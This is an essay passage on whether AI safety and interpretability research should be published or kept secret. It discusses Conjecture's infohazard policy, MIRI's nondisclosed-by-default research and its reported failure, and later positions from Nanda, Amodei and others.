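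The chance that someone else will make the same discovery matters for the same reason. If another group would publish the foundational finding two months later anyway, publishing now can bring dangerous AI at most about two months closer. The expected harm falls to 0.2 × 2 × 200 = 80, so publishing is again the better choice. H3 was probably such a case.

The rule also shows that Hobbhahn and Chan's central argument doesn't by itself justify secrecy. Suppose tools become k times as useful for both safety and capabilities. For an ordinary finding, the benefit is then 120k and the harm 20k, so publishing remains the better choice however large k is. Secrecy becomes the better choice only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. If the harm were 20k², for example, it would exceed the benefit once k passed 6.

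The harm from publishing may grow faster than the benefit, because far more people and money are available to exploit a capability insight than a safety one. But one commenter argued that this imbalance is a reason to publish. Interpretability had so few researchers in 2023, they said, that a handful of recruits would speed it up a lot, while one more idea would hardly affect the much larger capabilities effort.

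### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Some organisations have put secrecy into practice. Conjecture is a London AI safety company, not a nonprofit, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier helped to found EleutherAI. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks). It assigns each project to one of three levels:

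- Secret projects have a written list of named people who may know about them.
- Private projects are open to named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood.
- Anyone may know about public projects.

Conjecture defined harmful information broadly. The definition included code and theories that would make training faster, and even Conjecture's interest in a training technique somebody else had already published, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique. Where possible, staff were to share secret and private information in conversation rather than in writing. They signed nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior managers, would lose their job.

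Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. For a list of five people at 95%, it would be 77%. These figures assume that people behave independently, but even without that assumption, adding people to a list doesn't make it more likely that everyone on it keeps the secrets.

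Conjecture made it much easier to make a project secret than to make it public. Any employee could ask for a new project to be secret. The normal answer was yes, and Leahy, as the company's "infohazard coordinator", had to justify a refusal. A secret project could become public only if all of its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agreed. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, among others, for this outside role. Nobody outside the company had a similar role in checking whether a secret project needed to be secret.

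One reader noted that Conjecture's policy explains how to handle dangerous information but, apart from five examples, gives little help in recognising it. Project leaders and Leahy had to judge what was dangerous. Anthropic also tells outsiders little about how it judges difficult cases, and it has published far less about its procedure than Conjecture has.

Conjecture's secrecy policy still allowed it to publish interpretability research. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues there posted an interim report on using SAEs to separate features, an idea that became central to the field. The report came ten months before Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity". Outsiders can't easily judge whether the policy prevented any harm, because they wouldn't know what Conjecture kept secret.

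### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default research

MIRI's policy came earlier and mostly concerned research other than interpretability. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about the misuse of AI research.

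The policy mainly covered MIRI's search for a new way to build AI that would be transparent from the start. This would be an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. Interpretability research has a similar aim, but it tries to explain networks that developers have already trained.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why MIRI couldn't tell which results were safe to share. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and an alignment result of this kind would be safe to share widely. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought a theory of how to aim AI systems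 could turn out like either one, and that finding out which might take many years.

He also thought that secrecy would help researchers think. Staff reported avoiding ideas they weren't sure would be safe to share. They said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Hobbhahn and Chan largely overlooked this benefit, though the evidence for it is researchers' own impressions.

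MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. Publishing less would make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers would learn less from MIRI. Soares nevertheless predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

People described the policy's everyday effects differently. One said a project could simply be public if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be. Another had heard that the confidentiality rules were fairly paralysing for some people.

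### What MIRI later said about the results

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project, partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

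This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since very ambitious research often fails and MIRI might have got no further in public. But secrecy made it harder for anyone else to find the cause. If MIRI had published its attempts, outsiders could have looked for the flaw in the theory or tried a different implementation. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. Negative results are an item on the release checklist, and these came from the largest project of an organisation that expected to spend more than $7.4 million in 2020.

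MIRI did publish other work during this period. Its 2020 update highlights Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. It also covers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

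In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI's new chief executive repeated that the earlier research had largely failed and said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now hoped above all for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also planned to expand its research team to communicate its results better. MIRI said it had changed its strategy because it had lost hope in a timely technical solution and because the public had responded better than expected to its warnings, and it did not present the change as a judgement on secrecy.

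### Statements since 2025

Several people from the 2023 discussion have continued to publish, including Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda, who all co-authored the review of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. This is consistent with Bushnaq's earlier view, since he had wanted to prepare for secrecy but had not called for all research to be secret. A list of unsolved problems is also very different from the kind of understanding he thought would be dangerous.

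Nanda has changed his mind more about what interpretability can achieve than about publishing. In 2023 he hoped for a rigorous understanding of models, but in 2025 his team shifted its priority to specific safety problems. The team has continued to publish its tools and negative results. In 2023 he was also interested in using interpretability to guide training, which he expected to help both capabilities and alignment. Goodfire's published work on feature rewards is a later example of this approach.

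In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he urged other companies, academics and nonprofits to work on it. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He suggested that competitors who disliked that idea should invest more in interpretability themselves.

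Commercial value could make interpretability either more or less open. It gives companies a reason to pay for the research, and some of the results will probably reach the public. But if customers choose Claude because Anthropic can explain the model's decisions better, Anthropic has a reason to keep competitors from learning any method that improves those explanations. In the 2023 discussion, commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under pressure to help improve its models. One thought that a team can't stay separate from its company's goals for long, while another expected the team to have almost complete freedom. Amodei's essay shows that the company expected to profit from the research, but it doesn't settle that disagreement, because selling explanations is different from making a model more capable.

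Some proposals from 2026 would make research more open than it is now. The public platform that Lan and colleagues want would keep the kind of record that MIRI's critics wanted. Transluce has published the technical plan for its oversight model before doing most of the work. This is close to the reverse of MIRI's policy in 2018, when it explained its reasons publicly but kept the technical details private.
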